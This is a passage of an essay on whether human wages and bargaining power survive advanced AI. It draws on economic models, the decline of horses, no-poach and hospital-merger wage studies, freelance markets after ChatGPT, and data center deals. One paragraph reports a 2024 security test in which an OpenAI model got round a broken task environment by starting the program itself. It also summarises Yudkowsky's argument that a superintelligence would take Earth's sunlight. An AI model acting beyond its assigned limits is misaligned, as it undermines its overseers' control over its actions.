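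The right to leave helps people less when all the alternatives are similar. Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819 but kept most of the land and still demanded labor in return for its use. Raster found that former serfs who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days of work a week for about six hectares of land. But living standards fell in the decades after abolition, and the labor duties remained legal until the middle of the century.

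## Whether the value of human work falls to zero or only to a small share

Estonia's former serfs could move to another manor, but moving gained them only as much as the next landowner would give for their work. People who can choose freely among rival AI systems face the same limit. Mohseni expects the human share to fall toward zero once AI can do all of their work, while Restrepo expects wages to last. Both can be right, because wages can last even as the human share shrinks.

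### A shrinking share and a steady wage

In the earlier example of an economy of 100 people, a unit of compute does as much work as a person. With 10,000 units of compute, each person earns 0.5 and wages make up about 1 percent of output. With a million units, output is about 500,000 and the wage share is 100 times smaller, at 0.01 percent, but each person still earns 0.5.

Competition among employers therefore still raises pay in this economy. If people would accept 0.2, a lone employer could pay only that, while competing employers would pay 0.5. The competition premium is 0.3 per person however small labor's share becomes, and it disappears only if the competitive wage falls to 0.2.

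The size of the share depends on how much compute there is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 2023 estimate for all the world's computers was 10²¹, less than a thousandth of the combined total for eight billion brains, even using the low figure. If replacing a person took a brain's worth of compute, people could still earn most of the income for some time after AI had learned every job. But Restrepo also cites a long-run maximum of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and all human brains together would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to that.

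The share in Mohseni's payoff formula is a share of resources such as land and energy, which can't grow a hundredfold as output can. Under the formula, people with even 1 percent of the resources would be as well off as before AI if they could do a hundred times as much with each unit. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point. A steady wage therefore helps people only if it can still buy enough of all three.

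### When full automation lowers wages

The economist Phil Trammell, who took part in Patel's interview with Imas, has worked out what it would take for wages to fall. Trammell defines full automation as the point at which machines can make everything people consume without human help, for less than the human labor costs today. Almost any economic model then predicts much more output and a much smaller share for labor. Wages could rise or fall, depending on whether output grows by a larger factor than labor's share shrinks.

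Let AK stand for capital, such as robots and computers, adjusted for how productive it is. Let BL stand for labor, adjusted in the same way. The wage is again what one more worker would add to output. With B and L both equal to 1, three simple economies give these wages:

| Output | Wage when AK = 0 | Wage when AK = 99 | Wage when AK = 9,999 | Labor's share when AK = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
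| AK + BL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| √(AK + BL) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005% |
| (√AK + √BL)² | 1 | 10.9 | 101 | 1% |

In the economy with output AK + BL, machines are perfect substitutes for people. An extra worker adds B to output however much capital there is, so the wage stays the same as the number of machines grows.

Machines are also perfect substitutes for people when output is √(AK + BL), but this economy has decreasing returns to scale. Doubling both machines and people raises output by only 41 percent because something else, such as land, is in short supply. Each new machine therefore reduces the amount each worker adds to output.

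When output is (√AK + √BL)², machines can still produce everything alone, and doubling both inputs still doubles output. But people and machines are slightly more useful together than apart, which is enough to raise the wage a hundredfold. Wages would also rise if people and machines were perfect substitutes but doubling all inputs more than doubled output, for instance because a larger economy lets everyone specialize more.

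Trammell argues that workers would not necessarily get poorer if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, although people often reason that nobody would then hire them at a decent wage. A kilowatt-hour that could do the job would itself be worth a lot, which would make the owner of the power plant rich. Workers lose out if machines are close substitutes for them and the whole economy is also short of something that both workers and machines need.

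Trammell thinks this shortage has little effect at present, because natural resources earn a small part of total income. Suppose land earns a steady 5 percent of income. If labor and capital both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by about 21 percent. If they grow a millionfold, wages fall by half. In the earlier economy, where land earned half of all income, a hundredfold increase in work alone cut wages by 90 percent. As land gets scarcer, its share might well rise. Trammell claims constant returns only for economies not too different from today's.

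### Robots and tools

Even when robots are perfect substitutes for people, people can earn more than they could produce with their bare hands, because they still have equipment to work with. Suppose output is the square root of the product of equipment and workers, where a worker can be a person or a robot. The wage is then half the square root of the equipment per worker. If a robot costs as much as 100 units of equipment, it isn't worth building until each person has 100 units, when the wage is 5. From then on, owners add robots and equipment together, keeping 100 units per worker, so the wage stays at 5.

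If a better design then cuts the cost of a robot to 4 units, the wage falls to 1. Wages after full automation therefore depend on the cost of a robot relative to the equipment a worker uses, and that ratio can't be worked out from economic theory alone.

Wages can also fall because owners move their capital away from human workers. Suppose owners can put capital into fully automated plants, where each unit produces an amount A, or lend it as tools to a single worker, whose output is the square root of the tools. They move capital until the last unit earns the same in both uses. When A is 0.25, the worker has 4 units of tools and earns 1 after paying to use them. When A rises to 2.5, the worker has only 0.04 units of tools and earns 0.1. The worker is as skilled as before and land is not scarce, but capital earns more in the automated plants. In this example, the wage holds up only if the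 worker's own productivity grows as fast as A.

This is a gap in Restrepo's proof that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If the workers who move to the zone without AI need tools, the zone has to outbid the automated plants for them. (Workers who owned 4 units of tools could rent them to the plants for 10 and stop working.)

### An unreliable estimate of the future wage

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) to try to calculate where wages would end up. Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that, in their model, people keep their share of income, at least at first, if there is no limit to how complex useful tasks can be. If there is a limit, AI eventually does every task and the human share collapses.

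Korinek and Suh also calculated that wages would settle at a low level after full automation. Trammell argues that the calculation can't support this conclusion. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for how easily capital replaces labor and one for the relative weight of the two. They set both to match today's economy, then changed the first to make capital a perfect substitute for labor and left the weight unchanged. Trammell says there is no particular reason to leave it unchanged, and that Korinek agreed.

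A small example illustrates the problem. One worker with four machines produces 2 and earns 1, because output is √(machines × workers). Making the two perfect substitutes, with equal weights, changes output to

0.5 × machines + 0.5 × workers,

so the wage drops to 0.5. But someone who counts machines in sets of four would describe the same economy as 2 × √(sets × workers). The same change then gives

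sets + workers,

and the wage stays at 1. Automation halves the wage or leaves it alone depending on how one counts machines. Korinek and Suh's figure is therefore weak evidence for low wages, though the criticism gives no reason to expect high ones.

### Land, infrastructure and subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that wages could become very low for a reason that doesn't depend on this calculation: shortages, first of infrastructure and later of land and energy.

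The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If AI workers multiply much faster than factories, roads and other equipment, each worker has less equipment to use and adds less to output. But AI would also speed up construction and research, which would push wages up. Barnett finds it plausible that this second effect will outweigh the first for many years, even after AI is in wide use.

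Land and energy are harder to expand, and better technology can't keep increasing what they yield forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take about 1,100 years. Growth must therefore stop at some point, but this calculation doesn't establish when.

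Once it stops, Barnett expects a return to the conditions of farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, where populations grew until wages bought little more than survival. In those societies, wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people died and labor became scarcer. AI systems don't eat, so their numbers could keep growing even after human wages fell below subsistence. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this: programs can reproduce very quickly, and those that tend to reproduce more will come to outnumber the rest.

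The new floor would be the cost of running an AI that does the same work. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a machine did the work of four people on 100 watts, competition would push the value of one person's work toward 25 watts, too little to keep that person alive. Barnett expects machines to have such an advantage even on hardware no more efficient than the brain, because they don't get tired or lose concentration.

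Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are guesses, not results from a model. The 20-year figure must depend mainly on infrastructure expanding slowly, since Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits. Barnett and Trammell name nearly the same conditions for falling wages, but Barnett thinks they are more likely to hold.

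### Whether people can pay for what they use

A wage can fall below subsistence without falling much if the price of necessities rises. In the earlier economy with 100 units of land, one wage could rent one unit of land when people did all the work. When AI multiplies the amount of work by ten, the wage falls by about two thirds, but the land it can rent falls by nine tenths, to a tenth of a unit. Someone who needs more land than that to live on can no longer earn enough to rent it.

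Smith makes an exception for energy because of this danger. People need energy for food, fuel and manufactured goods, and if companies could make more compute simply by using more energy, they might profit from outbidding people for it until many starved. Smith thinks governments would prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting AI's energy use. The 2026 repost favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

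According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless*, people have a comparative advantage only in theory if the resources that keep them alive and working could produce more labor if used for AI. Competition among employers doesn't help, since none will pay more than the work is worth just because the worker's food has become expensive.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which people keep their jobs but earn less. Twelve specialists and two coordinators form companies, which can also run any number of copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. Before AI arrives, a specialist earns 4.15. When the AI is about as capable as the average person, all 14 people are still employed, but a specialist earns only 2.90. The price of their product falls by about as much, so they can still buy about as much of it, but less of anything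 that hasn't become cheaper.

When the AI is better than every human at both of the economy's tasks, specialists earn 0.39, which they accept because their outside option is worth only 0.25. Imas and colleagues also try an outside option of 1. In that case, as the AI gets better at coordinating with its own copies, companies made up only of AI become cheaper than human ones, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. If staying alive costs 1, the specialists who earned 0.39 couldn't live on their wages.

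### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an extreme case of the question of upkeep. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, is answering people who think it would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

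Comparative advantage shows that two countries gain by trading what they produce, but it assumes that both continue to exist and keep their land. It doesn't show that people can produce more with Earth's sunlight than an AI could. Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight for each of its eight billion people. To buy that share with work, each person would have to do work worth more to the AI than whatever it could do with 21 million watts.

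Keeping people alive would take much less energy than keeping Earth as it is. At 100 watts each, all human bodies together use 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that an AI that gets nothing in return would not give up even a tiny amount.

The argument is convincing against the idea that a rich AI will be generous simply because it is rich, but it depends on the AI always wanting more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such systems because persistence is profitable. He points to a 2024 security test in which an OpenAI model was supposed to break into a program. The program failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and got the answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that it produces a desire for the whole output of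 a star. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had before AI if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs.

### What happened to horses

The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007). The population fell by more than six million in the 1940s alone. Economists and AI researchers often cite this decline because it happened even though comparative advantage applied to horses too.

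Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the Department of Agriculture, describes how tractors replaced the animals. A 1943 study in the South had found that using tractors instead of mules cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half. About a third of American farms still worked horses or mules on at least one day in 1956, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days, and farmers had to feed them all year. In 1940, the number slaughtered for animal food equaled 6 percent of that year's decline in the number of horses and mules on farms. By 1956 it equaled 49 percent.

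Smith notes that horse feed became cheaper during the decline. Horses instead lost the competition for city land and for the human time needed to look after them. People might likewise become unable to afford some resource other than food.

Horse numbers later recovered. Kilby cites a survey that counted 9.2 million in 2003, by which time Americans kept horses mostly for recreation and company. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* reports an estimate of 6.7 million from a 2023 survey. Numbers recovered because people liked horses and could afford them. In Mohseni's terms, the recovery depended on care, since machines had permanently taken over the work horses used to do.

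The comparison with horses is limited because horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether to feed, breed or sell them. Horses couldn't live on rent, learn another trade or vote to tax the machines that replaced them. People can do all of these things as long as the law protects them, so we can learn little from the history of horses about what would happen to people with property or a public income. That history does show that work can keep some value and still be worth less than the worker's upkeep.

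Smith also gives examples in which people were outbid. Farm companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, markets sent local resources to richer buyers far away. These are closer parallels than the horses, because the people who went without had some legal rights but too little money.

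### How to tell the cases apart

Labor's share of income falls in all three of Trammell's economies, so it can't show which case applies. The number of jobs can't either, because in the example by Imas and colleagues, everyone at first stayed employed while pay fell by 30 percent or more.

A better sign is how much land, food and energy an hour's pay can buy. Ordinary inflation figures could hide a decline in this, because cheaper software and manufactured goods might offset higher rents and power bills. If wages kept up with average prices but bought less energy each year, Smith's exception would be occurring.

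Another useful measure is the share of total income that goes to owners of land and other natural resources. If that share stayed small while the supply of compute grew many times over, the economy would have close to constant returns, and Restrepo's steady wage would be plausible. If the share grew, that would support Barnett.

Wages could fall even without such a shortage, so the equipment available to workers is worth tracking. One warning sign would be falling investment in that equipment while investment in fully automated plants grew. Another would be a robot that could replace a person and cost little more than the equipment that person uses.

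A sudden drop in pay for one occupation would not show which view is right, because that can happen in Restrepo's model too. After the drop, the model sets the occupation's wage by the value of compute, which should decline during the transition and then level off, so the wage should level off too. Restrepo's prediction would fail if AI already did all the essential work and wages kept falling as more compute became available.

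## What rival buyers have paid for scarce human inputs

Nobody has yet observed wages in an economy where AI does all the essential work, but existing markets can test two predictions of the pricing logic. The price of something scarce should fall when a rival buyer disappears, and it should also fall when a cheap substitute appears, however many buyers there are. These markets can't show how AI systems would act as buyers, because the current buyers are companies and clients run by people.

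### When employers stop bidding

From at least 2005 until 2009, eight technology and film companies, including Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe, secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) estimated that these no-poach agreements lowered salaries at the eight companies by an average of 5.6 percent.

The agreements ended because the US Department of Justice began investigating them, which had little to do with engineers' value at the time. Gibson could therefore compare pay before and after, using salary reports that employees posted on the website Glassdoor. The comparison group was other technology companies, most often Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. In Gibson's *Policy Brief* (2021), an earlier account of the research, pay at the eight companies was about 5 percent below the others' until the end of 2009 and caught up by 2012.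 Stock bonuses were about 40 percent lower during the agreements, though fewer people reported them.

The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* estimates that the agreements cost workers about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million to settle lawsuits over the agreements.

The salary reports begin in 2007, when the agreements were already in force, so the estimate depends on how pay recovered after they ended. Apple and Google were growing quickly in those years and might have raised pay anyway. Gibson's controls for differences between employers reduce this problem but may not remove it.

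Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't measure the whole competition premium. The average company had about two agreements, each of which lowered pay by roughly 2.5 percent, and its engineers could still leave for Amazon or Microsoft. How much one bidder matters depends on how many others there are. In Bulow and Klemperer's simplest auction, the price with n bidders averages

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1).

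Losing one of ten bidders lowers that price by about 2 percent, while losing one of three lowers it by a third. Losing one of two leaves the seller with only the reservation price, unless the seller can haggle. So if only two AI systems needed people and one dropped out, people could lose far more than Silicon Valley's engineers did.

The case also supports the view that rival buyers can hold back from bidding. These companies competed hard in other ways, yet a few senior managers kept the agreements going for years. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2005, Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's Eric Schmidt, who replied that Google would fire the recruiter within the hour. In theory, each company had a reason to cheat, but the agreements lasted until a whistleblower and a government investigation ended them.

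Similar agreements lowered pay in more ordinary jobs. Many fast-food and other franchise chains had clauses that stopped their outlets from hiring one another's workers, until Washington State's attorney general began a campaign against them in 2018. A working paper co-written by Brian Callaci of the Open Markets Institute found that the campaign raised annual pay by 6.6 percent in the chains' job advertisements and by about 4 percent in workers' own reports. Few of these workers had rare skills, but experience with one chain's equipment and routines is probably worth most to another outlet of the same chain, and the clauses kept those outlets from bidding for it.

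### When employers merge

A merger removes a rival bidder openly and permanently. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) studied 84 American hospital mergers over a decade, comparing wages in areas where hospitals had merged with wages in similar areas without mergers. They included every hospital in an area, because even a hospital that did not merge can offer smaller raises once its staff have fewer other employers to choose from.

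They ranked the mergers by how much each one concentrated the local job market. The usual measure adds up the squares of the employers' percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when there is one employer. If two of three equal employers merge, it rises by about 2,200. In the top quarter of mergers, it rose by an average of 2,764 when they counted only hospitals and 790 when they counted all health care employers.

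Only this top quarter of mergers had a detectable effect on wages, and only for some workers. Microeconomic Insights' *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth*, the economists' own summary, gives these estimates for the four years after a merger:

| Workers | Wages compared with no merger |
|---|---|
| Nurses and pharmacy workers | 6.8% lower |
| Skilled staff outside medicine, such as benefits administrators | 4.0% lower |
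| Staff with little formal training, such as cafeteria workers | No effect found |

A nurse's training is worth much less outside health care, so a hospital merger can remove a large share of the employers who would pay for it. A hospital cafeteria worker can also work for a restaurant, a school or a hotel. The result suggests that competition from these other employers was already setting cafeteria workers' pay, so losing one hospital changed little.

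Mergers can also lower wages because new managers cut costs. To check this, Prager and Schmitt looked at mergers between hospitals in different areas, which bring in new managers but don't reduce the number of local employers. Wages didn't change after those mergers. This is good evidence that the loss of competition caused the wage decline, although the main estimates come from only about 21 mergers.

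Wages fell less where more nurses belonged to unions and where state law was more favorable to unions. This fits the earlier point that sellers who bargain well gain less from a second buyer. So a union might protect people from some of the harm if several AI developers merged.

The hospitals don't seem to have hired fewer people after merging, though this estimate is less precise. In the textbook account of monopsony, an employer lowers the wage by hiring fewer workers. Prager and Schmitt suggest that nurses may instead have lost bargaining power because they had fewer jobs to move to. If so, we could tell little from the number of people an AI system employs about whether competition was protecting their pay.

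### When a cheap substitute appears

Online freelance platforms are the opposite case, because they have thousands of clients and losing any one hardly matters. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave all of those clients a cheap source of drafts and translations at the same time.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on the freelance platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Together they completed 2.26 million contracts. Siddiq and Zhang compared the kinds of work that AI can do most directly, such as translation, with the kinds it can do least, such as audio and music production. They found these changes in the first group relative to the second:

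| Measure | Whole period after ChatGPT | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per worker | 7.0% fewer | 9.6% fewer |
| Lead in demand of workers with strong profiles | 6.2% smaller | 10.3% smaller |
| Lead in demand of higher-priced workers | 3.2% smaller, but possibly chance | 7.9% smaller |

After ChatGPT's release, the workers whose skills, qualifications and ratings had previously attracted the most demand lost much of their advantage, and clients shifted toward cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that buyers begin to treat different workers as interchangeable. If AI helps an average translator produce nearly what an excellent one does, clients can hire the average one instead. AI can therefore lower the price of expert work before it can do that work alone.

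The effects were largest at the end of the period, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the study has only one record of each worker's hourly rate, from March 2026, so it can't show how far rates fell. It also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by then, so it may understate the effects.

Earnings can fall much further than the number of jobs. An early version of *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT had barely affected. By October 2023, translators were taking 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs and earning 29.7 percent less from them. The earnings figure is uncertain because translators in the wider sample took no translation jobs in about four months out of five. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends heavily on how the calculation treats them.

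Other estimates vary with the type of work and the comparison group. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings. One study described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that demand fell by 30 percent for writing and 21 percent for software and web development, compared with more manual work. Another found that demand for writing and translation fell faster than the number of freelancers, so more people were competing for each remaining job.

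Sellers on these platforms did worse even though the platforms still had far more than two buyers. This supports the claim that competition among buyers can't keep a price above the cost of the substitute.

### How cheap the substitute was

Company spending records give a rough idea of that cost. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which manages other businesses' spending. All the businesses in the study paid for freelancers through online platforms in early 2022. By spring 2025, more than half had stopped.

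Stevens compared businesses that had relied heavily on freelance platforms with those that had used them little. Among the heaviest users, each $1 cut from freelance spending came with only $0.03 more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and among the next group, $0.30. If these amounts were the full cost of replacing a freelancer, clients would pay at most $0.30 for a job that had paid $1, and a freelancer who wouldn't work for less than $0.50 would lose it.

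The true cost is probably higher, because Stevens couldn't observe what businesses spent on engineers or equipment to put AI to use. The figures are also imprecise. Among the heaviest users, AI's reported share of spending rose by 0.8 percentage points and freelancers' share fell by 15 points, which implies about $0.05 rather than $0.03.

The drop in freelance spending may not be entirely due to AI either. A business that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in early 2022 may have been working on a project that was going to end anyway. Stevens notes that the heaviest users' spending was already out of line with the others' in late 2021.

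A substitute can also lower the price of work that people keep doing. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used AI and expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that clients who use the same tools base the price on the time a job takes with AI. Suppose a writer charges $100 for a ten-hour job and AI cuts the time to four hours. The writer gains if the fee stays at $100, but a client who knows the job takes four hours may offer $40. Thirty interviews can't show how common such offers are.

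### Work that gained from AI

Freelancers who build websites initially did better after ChatGPT was released. Qiao and colleagues found that these freelancers took 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more, though the earnings figure has the same weakness as the one for translators. Building a website involves planning, design and testing, which ChatGPT could help with but not complete alone.

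They explain the difference with a model in which AI makes workers more productive but also takes away some of their customers. Early improvements help workers because the productivity gain outweighs the lost customers. Past an inflection point the loss is larger, and every further improvement hurts them. The published version, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compares the original ChatGPT with the stronger GPT-4 and finds changes consistent with the model. In the earlier draft, some kinds of work went from gaining to losing, but none went from losing to gaining.

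Web development may since have passed that point, but the evidence is mixed. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of Upwork job postings fell by about 2 percentage points, the largest decline of any category. Mobile development's share rose by about 2.3 points over the same period, so clients may simply have moved from websites to apps.

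Chin and colleagues also checked whether work that people often do with ChatGPT was becoming a smaller share of Upwork postings. In 43 of 63 categories, the share fell where ChatGPT use was relatively high or rose where it was relatively low. Content writing postings, for example, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. The other 20 categories didn't fit this pattern, so the cost of a substitute explains only part of what happened.

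Clients also want new kinds of work because of AI, such as connecting it to a company's software or correcting what it produces. Fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than other postings in the same category and month. These budgets are what clients planned to spend, not what they paid, and larger ones may reflect larger projects as well as better pay. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers appear to complement each other. They describe the changes but don't claim that AI caused them.

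### What a developer offered for local consent

Local governments can refuse or delay data centers, so developers sometimes offer them community benefits agreements, which are contracts to pay for public projects or limit a development's effects. On September 1, 2026, Frederick County, Maryland, announced a $110 million agreement with the developer Catellus. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* called it the largest in the country. Third Way's *No free ride* cites a $20 million agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania.

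The Maryland money would have included $30 million for an elementary school and $14.5 million for job training. Catellus would also have made the data centers nearly 20 percent smaller and used 80 percent less drinking water, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026), which reprints the county's announcement. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reports that the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, turned the deal down thirteen days later.

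No rival developer seems to have been bidding for the county's agreement, so the $110 million wasn't a competition premium like those in the earlier auctions. The county had already approved data centers on the site, but Catellus wanted protection from a change of policy. WCBM's *SUN* (2026), an extract from a Baltimore Sun article, explains that the county would have fixed the development rules for at least eight years and possibly 13. It would also have promised not to rezone the land in a way that stopped the project, and to pay for its own legal defense of the approvals.

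That protection was valuable because local politics had turned against data centers. In June, voters in several Maryland counties voted politicians out in primaries. *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (WTOP News, 2026) cites observers who attributed this partly to frustration over proposed data centers. Fitzwater was running for reelection in November. By late October, *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026) described the industry's politics as changing faster than the county's leaders could easily handle.

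Elections can lead a developer to offer more even without a second bidder. Suppose a project is worth $2 billion to its developer, who sees a 5 percent chance that newly elected officials will stop it. A binding promise that removes the risk is worth up to $100 million to the developer. If the chance doubles to 10 percent, the promise is worth up to $200 million.

But the hostility that leads developers to offer more also makes it harder for officials to accept. Critics of the Maryland agreement objected that it would bind future county leaders, and the developer was paying for that commitment. The county described the rejection as part of a broader effort to manage growth, so the election may not have been the only reason for it. Still, an official who expects to lose office by signing has a much higher reservation price than one who only needs the offer to cover the cost of noise and traffic.

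Competition among AI companies may still have affected the offer indirectly. If they are all rushing to build, an approved site is worth more, and so is protecting it. In the example, the promise would be worth twice as much if the project were worth $4 billion. The public record of the Maryland deal doesn't separate this effect from that of local opposition.

### Offers that money could not settle

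A week before the Maryland announcement, the city council in Fredericksburg, Virginia, voted 7–0 against rezoning land for two data center buildings. *No Byte Tonight* (Kiser, 2026) reports that the council gave up a projected $23.4 million in tax revenue. The council was objecting only to the location, since it already had a special district for data centers and wanted to keep them inside it.

Some opponents seem unwilling to accept data centers anywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) draws on interviews with local officials, utility staff and community advocates in several states. Several interviewees said that over the previous six to twelve months, more residents had come to oppose data centers in general, rather than complaining about specific problems such as noise or air pollution. A developer can pay for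 quieter fans, but a resident who rejects data centers on principle may not accept any payment. The interviews don't show how many residents feel this way.

The guide also suggests that some communities have been inexperienced sellers. Even officials who had worked on data centers for years said they had learned about benefits agreements only in the previous six months. The researchers compared ten signed agreements, which should help other communities see what developers have accepted.

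The form of payment matters as well as the amount. Third Way's guide notes that data center operators in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, agreed to pay into a community fund every year for each center. Yearly payments last longer than a single one, but they depend on the operator continuing to pay. Some long-term promises, such as paying for cleanup after a center closes, remain untested, since several people interviewed for the guide knew of no data center that had ever closed.

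### Ways around a local refusal

Developers have several alternatives to paying a community, and each limits what they will offer. In Maryland, the simplest was to build under the existing approvals, which rejecting the agreement did not by itself cancel. The county lost the $110 million, and the developer lost its protection against later rule changes.

Courts can also remove voters' veto. On June 30, the Supreme Court of Maryland upheld a ruling that prevented a referendum on data centers in Frederick County (Key, 2026, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*). A developer has no reason to pay voters to approve a project if they can't vote on it.

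Developers' most common alternative is to build elsewhere, and many states pay them to come. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, 36 states subsidize data centers, and Virginia alone gives up nearly $1 billion a year in state and local revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* reports that ten states each lose more than $100 million a year to sales and use tax exemptions.

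The Federation estimates that a finished data center has an average of 157 permanent workers and that subsidies average $1.4 million to $2.1 million per permanent job. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $220 million to $330 million per data center, two to three times the Maryland offer. The comparison is rough because subsidies vary widely by place, but it shows that a county can collect a payment from a developer while taxpayers elsewhere in the state give up more.

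These subsidies show sellers undercutting one another, which can happen even when several AI companies need sites, if suitable sites outnumber the projects. Some governments are trying to stop the undercutting. *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that Governor Wes Moore announced a plan on September 23 to work with the legislature to repeal the state's 2020 tax exemption for data centers. Repeal would let the state keep more of what its sites are worth if developers have few good alternatives, but if they can easily move to a neighboring state that keeps its exemption, repeal may only drive them away.

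### A closer test in AI training

None of these studies covers a case where both the number of buyers and the cost of a substitute changed. The no-poach agreements and hospital mergers removed buyers without adding a substitute, while ChatGPT added a substitute without removing many buyers. Testing the claim that the premium shrinks as substitutes get cheaper requires both changes. One test would compare hospital mergers from before and after software could do much of pharmacists' work. If the claim is right, the later mergers should lower pharmacists' pay by less, because rival hospitals would already have been offering them less before merging.

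In a closer case, rival AI developers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check training material for their models, so they compete for an input that their own products may later replace. The gap between specialists' and generalists' rates for this work is easy to misread, because specialists also earn more elsewhere. Suppose a doctor gets $150 an hour for training an AI and could earn $130 in a clinic, while a generalist gets $25 and could earn $20 elsewhere. Their rates differ by $125 an hour, but the doctor gains only $20 an hour by choosing the AI work, and the generalist gains $5.

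The hourly rate also leaves out the risk that the work will suddenly stop. If the doctor keeps 40 hours a week free for a project at $150 an hour and it provides only 30, the doctor earns $112.50 for each hour set aside, less than the clinic would have paid. A fair measure of the premium would therefore compare total earnings with what the same person could have earned elsewhere. The theory predicts that this difference will shrink when a developer stops hiring in the person's field or when models learn to do that checking.

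Even that test would involve buyers who have to obey the law. Engineers, nurses and freelancers could all quit, and a government investigation ended the agreements in Silicon Valley. Their experience can help predict what buyers will offer when they have to persuade people, but it can't show whether powerful AI systems would limit themselves to persuasion.

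## Whether a high price ends itself, and whether its gains can last

Each answer that a specialist checks for an AI developer may help train a model that needs less checking. And the more specialists charge, the more a buyer saves by learning to do without them. So if rival AI systems bid up the price of human help, they may end up paying it for a shorter time.

### When a substitute is worth inventing

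A substitute for human work costs money to develop as well as to use. Suppose an AI system relies on people for ten tasks. A machine could do each task for 20, but developing it would cost 500. If people charge 100 per task, the machine saves 80 on each, or 800 in total, so it is worth developing. If people charge 25, the machine saves only 5 on each, or 50 in total, which is too little to justify the development cost.

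Competition among buyers can determine whether AI systems keep hiring people or replace them. Suppose each task is worth 100 to a system and the least people will accept is 25. A single system pays 25 and keeps hiring people. Two identical systems that want the same people bid the price up to 100, which gives each a reason to replace them.

Each system may also wait for the other to develop the machine. At 100 per task, neither gains anything by hiring people. A system that develops the machine ends up 300 better off. Its rival then has no competition for the people, so it hires them at 25 and gains 750 without spending anything on research. Waiting could delay the machine, although a developer that could sell it to others would have less reason to wait. People lose the whole premium as soon as either system has the machine.

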